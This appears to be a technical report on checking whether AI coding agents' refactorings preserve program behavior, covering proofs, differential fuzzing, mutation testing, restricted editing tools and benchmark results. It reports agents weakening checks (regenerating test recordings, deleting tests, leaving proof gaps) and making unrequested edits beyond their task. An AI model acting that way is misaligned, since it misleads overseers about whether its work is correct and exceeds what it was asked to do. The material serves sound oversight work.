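The gate must also ensure that the agent has not changed the statement being proved or left a gap in the proof. In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) ruled out both. They also compared fingerprints of the specification to confirm that it had not changed, and had Lean list every axiom the proofs relied on. A gate can run all of these checks automatically.

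### Proofs that break after a refactoring

Some projects already have proofs that their code meets a written specification. A refactoring can break such a proof even if the code still meets the specification. Here is a simplified version of an example from Mandiga and Li:

```lean
-- old
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10

-- new
private def helper (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := helper n
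```

Many proofs start by replacing a function's name with its definition. In the old version, this turns `lastDigit n` into `n % 10`, and the next step can use facts about remainders. In the new version, it produces `helper n`, which the next step can't simplify, so the proof fails.

Mandiga and Li measured how often correctness proofs still work after a refactoring that preserves behavior. They used a program to make 458 refactored versions of Lean functions, had Lean prove each one equal to its original, and then ran the original correctness proofs, unchanged, on the new versions. When the refactoring moved the function's body or one of its branches into a helper, only 4.3% of the benchmark's own proofs still worked, compared with 13.3% to 26.8% of the proofs written by three specialized models. All the proofs still worked when the refactoring only gave the function's result a temporary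 name.

These rates come from small functions and fairly small models. The functions with proofs supplied by the benchmark had a median length of one line, and the models had at most 32 billion parameters. Most of the failures were also easy to repair. Adding the helper's name to an existing command repaired 109 of the 139 failures where this fix applied.

A broken proof is therefore weak evidence that a refactoring changed the program's behavior. The gate can ask the agent to repair the proof and then check it with Lean. It can also reuse the old proof, given a proof that the two versions are equal. If new(x) = old(x) for every input, and old(x) always meets the specification, then so does new(x). Mandiga and Li left equality proofs out of their test because they wanted to know whether the old proofs would still work without help.

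An equality proof can be hard to find, even for a simple edit. Lean's standard commands proved nearly all of the versions that used helpers, temporary names or reversed conditions, but only 50 of the 122 that swapped two operands, such as changing `a + b` to `b + a`. Almost all the failures were in recursive functions, where the proof usually needs induction, which the fixed list of commands did not attempt.

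## Tests and generated inputs as evidence

If a gate can't prove that two versions are equivalent, it can still run both and compare the results. This works for most code that runs, including much of the code that equivalence checkers can't handle.

A test runs some code on a chosen input and checks the result. The test oracle decides whether the result is right. It may be a value that a programmer wrote down, or the old version's output. A passing test suite shows that the two versions agree on the inputs tried, for the outputs checked. Suppose the condition in the invoice example has its own function and test:

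```python
def needs_invoice(balance):
    return balance > 0

def test_needs_invoice():
    assert needs_invoice(50)
    assert not needs_invoice(-20)
```

If an agent changes `>` to `>=`, the test still passes because neither balance is zero. A test can also use the right input but check too little, as when a test of `totals` ignores key order.

### Existing tests

A project's regression tests cost a gate almost nothing, since the automated build usually runs them anyway.

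Gröninger and colleagues measured how often a project's own tests expose a change in behavior. They labeled 224 changes to single functions in popular Python projects by hand and found that 131 altered behavior. The projects' tests exposed only 10 of these, or 7.6%, but 92 of the 131 had no test results, for instance because the project didn't build. Among the 39 that had results, the tests exposed about a quarter. The rate may be higher for an agent's fresh edits, because the changes in the study came from the projects' histories, and developers usually fix a change that fails the tests before they merge it.

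Tests often don't run the changed lines. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,877 merged pull requests by agents. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, and in 64.8% of the Python pull requests they ran none. Coverage was especially low in error-handling blocks, where tests missed 81% of the lines that agents had added in Python. If no test runs a changed line, the gate should report "unknown" for that line, even if the whole suite passes.

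### Recording the old version's outputs

To test whether a change preserves behavior, an automatic check can run the old version on many inputs, save the outputs, and require the new version to reproduce them. Nobody has to work out the correct outputs. The saved outputs include any errors caused by bugs in the old version, and full equivalence requires the new version to reproduce those too.

Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, asked agents to move 20 real projects to a different programming language, framework, platform or build tool without changing their behavior. They recorded 130,118 checks from the original projects and kept them hidden from the agents. Agents completed the migration in 340 of 520 runs. Of those 340 runs, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks, but only 26% (88 runs) passed all of them.

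Six other agents then had an hour each to find a remaining difference in each of the 88 projects. They had to supply a test that passed on the original and failed on the new version three times in a row. They succeeded for 60 of the 88 projects, with a median time to a counterexample of 17 minutes. In one project, the original accepted a comma as the decimal separator in a time, such as `21:59:43,10`, but the new version treated it as plain text.

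A migration changes far more code than an ordinary refactoring, so the failure rate doesn't apply to smaller edits. But these projects averaged over six thousand checks each, and two-thirds of the versions that passed every check still behaved differently somewhere. In another 30 runs, the new version passed every check although the agent hadn't completed the migration. An untouched program always passes a comparison with itself, so a gate needs separate evidence that the agent did the requested work.

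The gate can find only differences in what it records. *Proving an AI-Written AST Visitor Migration Did Not Break SQL Semantics* (coldWater, 2026) describes a migration at Databend, a database company, in which AI rewrote the code that walks through the syntax trees of database queries. The developers ran the old and new code on the project's existing test queries and recorded every visit to a part of the tree, in order. The recorder did not sort the visits or remove duplicates, because that would have hidden a part that the new code visited twice or too late. A separate program compared the recordings under rules that people had written. coldWater says the result covers only the trees that the test queries produced.

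### Differential fuzzing

Differential fuzzing automatically generates many inputs, runs the original and changed code on each, and compares the outputs. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses it to measure how often language models break code and how often existing tests catch the errors.

Dristi and Dwyer gave six models short Python programs from three collections of programming exercises: HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. They used two prompts, one for simplifying the code and one for making it faster. Both included an instruction to return the program unchanged if the model couldn't edit it safely. This produced 4,368 refactorings, of which they analyzed the 3,538 that remained after removing those that failed to compile or timed out.

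A fuzzer generated 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each complete program. The inputs had to satisfy rules about types and permitted values, which GPT-4 proposed and people checked. A refactoring counted as not equivalent to the original if their outputs differed on even one input. The share of refactorings that failed this test ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. The other models, CodeLlama, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5 and Olmo-3, fell within that range.

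| Collection | Tests per exercise | Refactorings analyzed | Not equivalent | Not equivalent, but passed the tests | Share of accepted refactorings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 | 5.6% |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 | 6.8% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 | 9.6% |
| All | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 | 7.2% |

The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that every equivalent refactoring passes the tests. Across all three collections, 3,538 − 933 = 2,605 refactorings were equivalent. Adding the 202 wrong ones that also pass gives 2,807, and 202 / 2,807 is about 7%. The true share may be higher, because the fuzzer can also miss differences.

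APPS had the most tests per exercise but also the highest share of accepted refactorings that were wrong. Its programs are more complex, and Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of its tests follow the same paths through the code.

The models in this study are old, and the programs are short exercises. Current models make fewer mistakes on such programs, but agents now refactor whole repositories, where there is more to break. Hong and colleagues ran newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *RefactorPlatform* (2026), the best setup passed 86% of the attempted repository-scale refactorings, at $0.13 per success. *CodeTaste* (2026) evaluates 100 large refactorings using each repository's own tests and rules about which code patterns should appear or disappear. The refactorings that pass such tests can include undetected changes like the 202 above.

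Many repositories also lack usable tests for the code being changed. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had models refactor 150 files from 15 Java projects. Tests aimed at the changed code gave conclusive results for only 65 of the 1,455 resulting versions, and 60 of those versions passed.

### How many inputs are enough

Suppose two versions differ on a fraction p of inputs, and a gate draws n inputs independently at random. Each input misses the difference with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all of them miss it is

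(1 − p)ⁿ

| Fraction p of inputs that reveal the difference | Chance that 2,000 inputs all miss it | Inputs needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 2 in a billion | about 300 |
| 0.001 | 14% | about 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 82% | about 30,000 |

The last column is roughly 3/p, so 2,000 matching results are good evidence that p is below about 0.0015. That may not be low enough. If a company sends 10,000 invoices a day, an error rate of 0.0015 means 15 wrong invoices a day.

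The result holds only for the distribution the gate draws its inputs from, because p depends on that distribution as well as on the edit. Suppose the gate draws balances uniformly from −100,000 to 100,000 cents. Only a balance of 0, one of 200,001 possible values, reveals the change from `>` to `>=`, so 2,000 inputs have a 99% chance of missing it. If the gate instead draws the balances of real customers, 30% of whom owe nothing, 20 inputs have less than a 0.1% chance of missing it.

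Real data has gaps too. If every test uses an invoice from 2026, the tests can't reveal a fault that occurs only on February 29, no matter how many there are. An attacker can also search for an input that triggers a fault, however rare that input is in ordinary use.

Most fuzzers try boundary values such as 0 and −1 and modify inputs that have already reached new parts of the code, rather than drawing each input independently. This often finds differences faster than random sampling, but the formula then no longer gives the probability of missing one. For the 2,000 inputs in Dristi and Dwyer's study, the formula gives only a rough idea of what differences could go undetected.

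### Reaching code that is hard to run

A fuzzer needs a function it can call. Many functions in real projects work only with a database connection, a web request or an object that other code has prepared. ChangeGuard, the tool by Gröninger and colleagues, runs such a function by itself and invents whatever is missing:

1. It puts the old and new versions of the function into one program.
2. When the code needs a missing value, a small language model predicts its type, such as an integer or a list. The tool then picks a specific value, for example 0, −1 or a number that appears in the function.
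3. Each version gets its own copy of the value, so if one version changes a list, the other is unaffected.
4. The tool compares the two runs and tries again with other values, up to 300 times, until it finds a difference.

When code calls an outside function, ChangeGuard makes up a result or sometimes an error. The table compares its verdicts on the 224 labeled changes with those of the projects' own tests.

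| Verdict | ChangeGuard: 131 changes that altered behavior | ChangeGuard: 93 that preserved it | Existing tests: 131 that altered behavior | Existing tests: 93 that preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 91 | 27 | 10 | 2 |
| Same | 12 | 48 | 29 | 18 |
| Inconclusive | 28 | 18 | 92 | 73 |

ChangeGuard detected 69.5% of the changes in behavior, and 77.1% of its "different" verdicts were correct. A gate depends more on the "same" verdicts. ChangeGuard got 12 of its 60 "same" verdicts wrong, and the existing tests got 29 of 47 wrong. These shares depend on the sample, in which more than half of the changes altered behavior.

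Twenty-one of the 27 false alarms involved edits that moved, removed or changed a call to another function. ChangeGuard has no information about what the other function does, so it counts any difference in the calls as a difference in behavior. If an agent moves three lines into a new helper function, the tool will probably raise a false alarm. It also handles only one changed function at a time and assumes the code gives the same result on every run.

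If an agent renames a function, tests that call it by its old name no longer work. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a language model write a small Java class that reaches the changed code through public functions that exist in both the old and new versions. The model then writes tests for this class, and the tool runs them on both versions.

In one of their examples, a function copied some items into a new list and returned it. A refactoring replaced this with `Arrays.asList(tokens)`, which returns a fixed-size list of the same items. A test that only reads the list passes on both versions, but a caller that adds an item now gets an error.

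On 183 refactoring commits, SemaDiff detected 53 of the 95 that changed behavior, missed 37, and failed to run on 5. It raised no false alarms on the other 88. About 30% of its "preserving" verdicts were wrong, in a sample where about half of the commits changed behavior. The model SemaDiff uses was right more often when it gave a verdict without running anything, but it then raised false alarms.

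*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) looks for a public function that leads to the changed code and tells the model which changed lines its tests have not yet reached. On 463 pull requests to Python projects, the tests reached an average of 90.7% of the changed lines and found a difference in behavior in 78.2% of the requests. Most of these differences were probably intended, since the requests included new features and bug fixes.

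*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) calls a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one only a "weak catch", because the change in behavior may be deliberate. For a gate that checks a claim of "no functional change", a weak catch is enough to refute the claim even if the change was deliberate, provided that the test checks something that matters to the chosen observer.

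### Measuring the strength of a test suite

Coverage is the share of lines or branches that the tests run. Low coverage shows where evidence is missing, but tests with high coverage can still miss a fault. The two tests of `needs_invoice` cover the whole function.

Tests that agents write often check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by agents and found weak or no explicit checks in 80.2% of them. A typical weak check confirms only that a result exists. The figure overstates the problem because it ignores checks that were already in a file. Among newly created files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data ends in July 2025, so current agents may do better. A gate that compares the complete outputs of the code before and after a change doesn't depend on these checks.

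Mutation testing measures whether tests notice faults. A tool makes small changes to the program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test detects it. The mutation score, in the definition used by *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), is

killed mutants / (killed mutants + surviving mutants)

The count excludes mutants that behave like the original. Here are three mutants of `balance > 0`:

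| Mutant | Balance of 50 | Balance of −20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `balance < 0` | detects it | detects it | killed |
| `balance != 0` | misses it | detects it | killed |
| `balance >= 0` | misses it | misses it | survives |

The score is 2/3. The surviving mutant shows that the tests are missing a balance of zero, and adding a test with that input raises the score to 1. In larger programs, someone has to decide which surviving mutants are equivalent to the original.

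A high mutation score is weaker evidence than it may seem, and high coverage can also mislead. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that the link between mutation scores and real faults found becomes much weaker after controlling for test suite size. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when models wrote tests from code that already contained a bug, coverage was little help in predicting whether the tests would detect that bug.

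Mutation testing is most practical for a gate when it is limited to the lines the agent edited. The gate can mutate the old version of those lines and run the tests. If most of these mutants survive, a pass on the agent's version is weak evidence that the change preserves behavior.

### Unstable tests and side effects

Some tests pass on one run and fail on the next, for instance because they depend on the clock or the order in which threads run. If each of 1,000 tests fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, 63% of complete runs contain at least one false alarm. Hu and colleagues remove details such as timestamps from the output, rerun every test on both versions, and discard any whose result changes.

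Discarding every test that gives different results on repeated runs can hide a real fault. Suppose an agent removes a lock, and a test that always passed on the old version now fails once in ten runs. If a rerun gives a different result, the check discards the test that could expose the fault. The check should therefore discard a test only if it is also unstable on the old version, and otherwise report the new instability as a difference between the versions.

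Side effects need care because the gate runs both the old and new versions of the code. If they share a database, the old version may change records that the new one then reads, so each should start with its own copy. For emails and payments, the gate can use a stand-in that records each request without sending it, then compare the two lists of effects, as an equivalence checker does.

Mocks, which stand in for real components during a test, can hide a fault if they accept any request and always return the expected answer. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents' commits that changed tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other authors' commits.

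### When the agent edits the tests

An agent may need to edit tests during a refactoring, for example to update the name of a function. But if it changes the code and the expected result together, the suite can pass even though the behavior has changed. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pass after such an edit may mean either that the specification was improved or that a requirement was weakened.

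Recorded outputs are especially easy to weaken, because one command can often replace them all with the new version's outputs. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that agents had changed test files in 37% of 1,259 performance fixes. Most of the test files Codex changed were recordings it had regenerated in a single project. Such an update may be correct, but the new recordings can't show that behavior stayed the same. A gate should make its own recordings from the old commit and store them where the agent can't change them.

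Agents also remove checks. Dipongkor and colleagues looked at Java requests that didn't already have full coverage and in which the agent's test changes hadn't improved it. In these requests, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) looked for tampering in 504 steps of work by four coding agents. The agents had removed 101 lines containing checks from existing test files, but their code never passed the edited tests while failing the original ones. Removing a check is therefore a reason to look more closely, but doesn't prove that the agent is hiding a fault.

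A gate can handle edited tests in three steps:

1. It restores the old test files and runs them on the new code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, also resets test files before scoring, according to *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026).
2. It runs the agent's new tests on the old code. If behavior is unchanged, they should pass there too.
3. If a test fails only because of a renamed function, it updates the name and nothing else, and shows a reviewer any other edits to the tests.

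Running new tests on the old code catches an agent that writes tests to match its own mistake. If the agent adds `assert needs_invoice(0)` along with the altered condition, the test passes on the new version and fails on the old one.

### Costs compared with proof

| Method | Reported cost | What a pass covers |
|---|---|---|
| ChangeGuard | About five minutes for all 300 runs, from the reported average times | The values tried in one function |
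| DiffTestGen | $0.04 and 16 minutes per pull request | The generated tests |
| Search by agents, as in SWE Refactor Bench | Up to six agent-hours per project | The inputs the agents tried |
| ARDiff, an equivalence checker | An average of 50 seconds per equivalent pair | Every input, under the tool's assumptions and any loop bound |
| Proofs written by language models | Roughly $4 per model and pair, including the study's other experiments | Every input, within the limits of the checker and solver |

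These costs are not directly comparable because the proofs cover small functions, while the tests can run code from complete projects. The table also omits the work of setting up a fuzzer. *DIFUZZI* (2026), which presents a tool for automating that work, reports that three earlier studies needed substantial manual effort to configure and run differential fuzzing.

Proof has a clear advantage over random testing when a difference is rare. To have a 95% chance of finding a difference that affects one input in a million, a gate needs about three million random inputs. Running them all on one version takes 50 minutes at a millisecond each, or 35 days at one second each, which is common for tests that start a database. An equivalence checker that can handle the function may determine whether the versions differ in under a minute.

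## Editing tools that can make only safe changes

The checks described so far examine an edit after the agent has made it. An alternative is a restricted edit interface, a set of editing tools that can make only certain kinds of change. An agent whose tools can only add comments cannot turn `balance > 0` into `balance >= 0`, by accident or on purpose.

Most coding agents have much broader tools: a file editor that can replace any text and a shell that can run any command. When a user asks the agent to add comments to code, these tools don't prevent it from changing the code as well.

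### A tool that adds comments

Suppose an agent has only two tools, one that reads files and one that adds a comment. To add a comment, it supplies a file, a line number and some text. The core of such a tool for Python could look like this:

```python
def add_comment(path, line, text):
    old = read_file(path)
    if not is_plain_prose(text):
        return "Refused: use one line of ordinary prose."
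    new = insert_line(old, line, "# " + text)
    if not comments_only(old, new):
        return "Refused: this would change more than comments."
    write_file(path, new)
    return "Added."
```

A call goes through these steps:

1. The tool reads the current version of the file.
2. It checks the text. It refuses line breaks and invisible characters, as well as anything that resembles a directive, such as `type: ignore`.
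3. It builds the new version in memory, adding the `#` itself and copying the indentation of the line below.
4. It compares the two versions with the check for comments-only changes.
5. It saves the file only if the comparison succeeds. Otherwise it returns the reason, and the agent can try another position or wording.

In the invoice example, the agent could call `add_comment("billing.py", 12, "Customers who owe nothing get no invoice.")`. The tool would put that sentence above the condition. The agent can't use any of the three arguments to edit the condition.

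The text to refuse depends on the language:

| Comment style | Text to refuse | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Python `#` | A line break | The rest of the text would become code |
| C `//` | A line break, or a backslash at the end | The backslash would pull the next line of code into the comment |
| C `/* */` | `*/` | It ends the comment |
| Java, either style | `\u` | `\u002a\u002f` spells `*/`, and even a path such as `C:\users` stops the file from compiling |

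Other mistakes depend on where the new line goes. If line 12 is inside a multi-line string, such as a letter to customers, the new line becomes part of that string. The new line's text is harmless in itself, so only the final comparison catches the mistake.

Line numbers also go out of date, because every new comment moves the code below it. If the agent adds a comment at line 12 and then uses an old line number for one further down, the second comment ends up one line too high. The program still works, but the comment may describe the wrong statement. To prevent this, the tool can require the agent to quote the line that the comment belongs above, and refuse the edit if the quotation doesn't match the line at that number.

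The guarantee comes from the final comparison, which a gate could also run after the agent has finished. Limiting the input is still useful because the agent finds out about a mistake at once, so one bad edit doesn't cause the gate to reject thirty good comments. The limits also block most code edits if the comparison has a gap, as Black's does when it skips the names in a `global` statement.

A practical version also needs to replace and delete comments, since old ones may be wrong. It should change only comments that look like prose, because otherwise the agent could delete a directive. Docstrings need a separate tool because programs can read them.

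### How a semantic rename works

A text editor can rename a function by replacing every occurrence of its name, but this also changes unrelated functions that happen to have the same name. A semantic rename uses the structure of the program to work out which occurrences refer to the chosen function. To rename `_check` to `_require_nonnegative`, a tool takes these steps:

1. **Resolve the name.** It finds the definition that the selected `_check` refers to.
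2. **Find the references.** It searches the project for every use of that definition, including imports in other files. For a method, it also has to find the versions that subclasses define.
3. **Check the new name.** It confirms that the language allows the name and that nothing else in the affected code already uses it.
4. **Update every use.** It changes the definition and all the references together, or changes nothing.

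The third step prevents errors that are easy to overlook. Suppose an agent tries to rename `_check` to `name`. The function `totals` already uses `name` for the customer in its loop, so the call `_check(amount)` would become `name(amount)`, and Python would try to call a string. The tool has to refuse the rename. It can also resolve all the names again after an edit and confirm that each one still refers to the same definition.

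Integrated development environments (IDEs), the programs in which many developers write code, have offered such operations for decades. *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual workflow of the refactoring engine, the part of the IDE that performs them. The engine first checks some conditions, called preconditions, then prompts for details such as the new name, checks the remaining preconditions, and generates the edits. For example, an engine should not make a Java method static (belonging to a class rather than an object) if a subclass overrides it.

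### How agents get access to these operations

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, has a rename tool that uses the same function as the rename command in the editor VS Code. According to Kiro's *Refactoring made right*, the tool first checks whether VS Code can rename the symbol, then requests a list of all the necessary edits. In Kiro's example, renaming one JavaScript function requires changes to eight references and three imports across four files, and the agent makes them all in one call. A second tool moves a file and updates the imports that refer to it.

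The analysis comes from a language server, a program that finds information about a project's code, such as where it uses a function. VS Code has built-in support for JavaScript and TypeScript. For Python, Go and Java, Kiro uses whichever language extensions the user has installed, so the quality of a rename depends on them. In the command-line version, users who want language servers must turn them on separately for each project.

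JetBrains, maker of the IDE IntelliJ IDEA, lets outside agents such as Claude Code and Codex use its refactoring engine through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. JetBrains' *MCP Server* documents the tool `rename_refactoring`, which takes a file, a symbol's current name and a new name. The tool updates references throughout the project and returns a success or error message. Several symbols in a file may share a name, such as a variable `total` in each of two functions, so a gate should confirm that the tool renamed the right one.

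The same server also lets agents apply patches, overwrite files and run shell commands. Users can switch off each tool separately, so they could leave on only the tools for reading, searching and renaming. However, Claude Code and Codex also have their own editors and shells, which IntelliJ IDEA's settings don't control.

Some editing tools use the structure of code but don't ensure that their edits preserve its behavior. For instance, Kiro has a tool that edits functions, classes and imports through the syntax tree. It can find a function more reliably than a text search, but it can also replace that function with a faulty one.

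An agent might not use a rename tool if it also has a text editor. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) gave three Claude models a choice between text search and a language server. The models used the language server about half the time when finding every call to a function, but at most 6% of the time when finding the files relevant to a bug report.

In Xu's small study, the language server supplied information, and the agents made the edits themselves. With text search, they completed all the multi-file renames correctly. With a language server that returned only the location of each reference, they failed three-quarters of the renames because they missed a call. A tool that makes all the edits itself avoids this kind of mistake. But even complete lists of references were not enough in this study, because the renames also required changes to comments and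 strings, which a language server doesn't list as references.

### Bugs in refactoring engines

Program analysis makes agents "safe and reliable", as the full title of Kiro's article puts it, only if the engine's preconditions cover every case that could go wrong. Soares, Gheyi and Massoni explain in *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines* that they often don't, because preconditions are difficult to define formally and turn into code. Developers therefore usually write them case by case, and even widely used engines contain serious bugs.

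Wang, Xu and colleagues collected 518 bugs in the Java refactoring engines of Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans, from reports that developers resolved between 2005 and 2024. In 242 cases, the refactored program no longer compiled, and in 106 the engine crashed, problems a user would notice quickly. In 66 cases, the program compiled but behaved differently. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, which draws on the same collection, confirmed 41 changes in behavior with tests that pass before the refactoring and fail after it.

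One of the bugs was in Eclipse's "Make Static" refactoring. The original method creates a second object, whose counter is 10 higher than the first one's, and calls that object to print its counter, so the program prints 15. After the refactoring, the call goes to the first object and the program prints 5. Eclipse gave no warning. Wang and colleagues then tried similar programs in IntelliJ IDEA and found a related bug, which JetBrains has since fixed.

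Of the 326 bugs with an available fix, 165 came from generating the wrong edits and 62 from faulty precondition checks. Renaming accounted for 49 of the 518 bugs, compared with 149 for extracting code into a new function, variable or class. These counts depend partly on how often people use each refactoring, so they don't show how likely any one operation is to fail.

*Systematic Testing of Refactoring Engines on Real Software Projects* (2013) measured failure rates by applying Eclipse's refactorings at many places in five Java programs and three C programs. The tests found 77 new bugs in the Java engine and 43 in the C engine, but only 1.4% of the Java refactorings and 7.5% of the C refactorings failed. A refactoring counted as failed if the engine reported a problem or the result didn't compile, so the rates leave out silent changes in behavior.

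Python is harder for a refactoring engine because a variable's type is often unknown until the program runs. In *Bugs in the Shadows*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used Rope, a Python refactoring library, to attempt 1,152 refactorings of the text-processing library TextBlob. A type checker and manual review found new errors after 480 of them. In 316 of those, the researchers had deliberately chosen a Python keyword, such as `class`, as a new name, and Rope had accepted it. Of the remaining attempts, 164 failed, or about 20%. The researchers traced the failures to 29 bugs, some of which also occurred in the IDEs PyCharm and PyDev.

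In one example, Rope renamed a method called `__lt__` to `compare`. Python calls `__lt__` automatically when a program compares two objects with `<`, so the comparison stopped working. Rope had updated every place where the name appeared, but code that uses `<` calls the method without naming it.

Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, returned to 217 of these refactorings that had seemed to succeed. An experienced Python developer examined the diffs and judged that 64 of them had changed the program's behavior. Here is a simplified version of one case:

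```python
class WordList(list):
    def append(self, item):
        super().append(Word(item))

    def extend(self, items):
        for item in items:
            self.append(item)
```

The researchers asked Rope to inline `extend`, which means replacing each call with the method's body and deleting the method. Rope deleted the method but left a call to it in place. The program still ran because `WordList` inherits another `extend` from Python's built-in list, but that version stores plain strings instead of `Word` objects.

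Inlining caused 52 of the 64 changes in behavior and renaming caused only four, so a cautious interface could offer renaming but not inlining. The 64 cases came from 13 distinct bugs, and Rope's developers accepted 12 of the reports. The researchers found none of these bugs in PyCharm, PyDev or VS Code. All the code came from one library, and the developer who judged the changes saw only the diffs, so the 29% rate doesn't apply to Python refactoring in general.

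A pass from a refactoring engine is therefore good evidence that a simple Java rename preserves behavior, but weaker evidence that restructured Python code does. After any such refactoring, a gate should still build the project and run its tests, which catches the most common failures with little extra work.

### References that the engine cannot see

A rename can also fail when the engine has no bug. Suppose a settings file tells the invoice program which function to use for checking amounts:

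```text
validator = "billing._check"
```

When a language server renames something in the code, it doesn't update names stored as strings in the program's settings, so the program fails when it next loads those settings. Renames also miss names used in calls like `getattr(billing, "_check")` in Python, in Java reflection, and in database records or web addresses.

IDEs can also search comments and strings for the old name, but a string containing `check` may have nothing to do with the function. Changing all such strings can break the program, and so can changing none of them. After a rename, a gate can at least search the project for the old name and show a reviewer any remaining matches. If the function is part of a published library, the search also misses other people's programs that use the library.

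An agent can help here by reading the settings file and working out what the string is for. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026) describes a system that divides the work in a similar way. When a developer renames a class, agents look for other names that should change too, and the developer can narrow down the list. The IDE's refactoring tools then make the edits, so the model doesn't have to write the new code.

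### Unrequested changes in SWE-MISBEHAVIOR

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies how often agents go beyond a narrowly defined task, and whether better tools prevent it. The benchmark has about 7,400 tasks based on 115 Python repositories. In each task, an agent has to write one function, delete or move code, or run or test a function. Each combination of agent and model attempted a sample of 1,000 tasks.

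The benchmark has 11 measures of misbehavior. For four of them, a program compares syntax trees to find invalid syntax, altered function signatures, changes to a function's body or docstring, and changes to the surrounding code. Three others cover files that the agent created, edited or deleted without being asked. A language model judges the remaining four, including whether the agent read the right files and completed the task.

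The table shows two of the 11 measures: changes to a function's body or docstring for two kinds of task, and edits to other files for the third. The last column averages all 11 measures, weighting the three kinds of task equally. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Model | Changed the docstring when writing a function | Changed a function's body or docstring in file-management tasks | Edited other files when running or testing a function | Average of 11 measures |
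|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | GPT-5 | 50.5 | 25.0 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| smolagents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 | 21.5 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| smolagents | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22.0 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 59.3 | 38.0 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.2 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 18.2 |
| OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| Agno | GPT-5 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 18.8 |
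| Agno | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 16.9 |
| Agno | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 3.8 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 16.9 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2 | 30.0 | 8.5 | 10.4 |

The file-management figures are the most relevant to refactoring. In half of these tasks the agent moves a function to another file, and in the other half it only deletes a file, so the rate among moved functions is probably about twice the figure in the table, or around 60% for Claude Code. The tree comparison counts every change, including some that may have been harmless or even necessary, since a function in a new file sometimes has to refer to its helpers differently.

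Agno's low figures in the middle columns don't indicate good performance, since it left invalid syntax in 32% to 58% of the tasks that involved writing a function and failed at least 70% of the file-management tasks. All the models date from 2025, so current agents may do better.

### Instructions compared with tools

Do and colleagues then tried to reduce these rates for two agents, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first added twelve rules to the prompt, including "Limit all changes strictly to what the task requires". Next they removed the rules and gave the agents five tools. One tool finds the files that use a function, and another finds the files that a given file imports. The other three extract a function's text, replace a function's body, and delete a function.

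The full system, CODE-KIT, combines the two approaches. Before each task, a separate language model selects the rules and tools that the agent will need. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | Average misbehavior, smolagents | Average misbehavior, OpenHands | Changed body or docstring, smolagents | Changed body or docstring, OpenHands | Failed the task, smolagents | Failed the task, OpenHands |
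|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.8 | 18.2 | 11.9 | 16.9 | 32.1 | 40.1 |
| Rules in the prompt | 13.0 | 17.0 | 11.7 | 18.6 | 44.0 | 46.9 |
| All five tools | 10.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 | 9.6 | 52.6 | 38.8 |
| CODE-KIT | 6.1 | 12.3 | 0.3 | 10.7 | 23.9 | 24.8 |

The rules barely changed the average, raising it slightly for smolagents and lowering it slightly for OpenHands, but both agents failed more tasks with them. In Xu and Wu's experiment, by contrast, one extra sentence stopped Codex CLI from rewriting existing code. That sentence settled a specific conflict between the documentation and the code, while most of the rules for smolagents and OpenHands were general advice to be careful.

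CODE-KIT reduced average misbehavior by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands. The five tools alone reduced it by 17% and 13%, so much of the benefit came from adding rules and selecting only what each task needed. When all the tools were available, agents sometimes chose the wrong one. For example, an agent that only had to delete a file tried to create a helper program with the function-writing tool.

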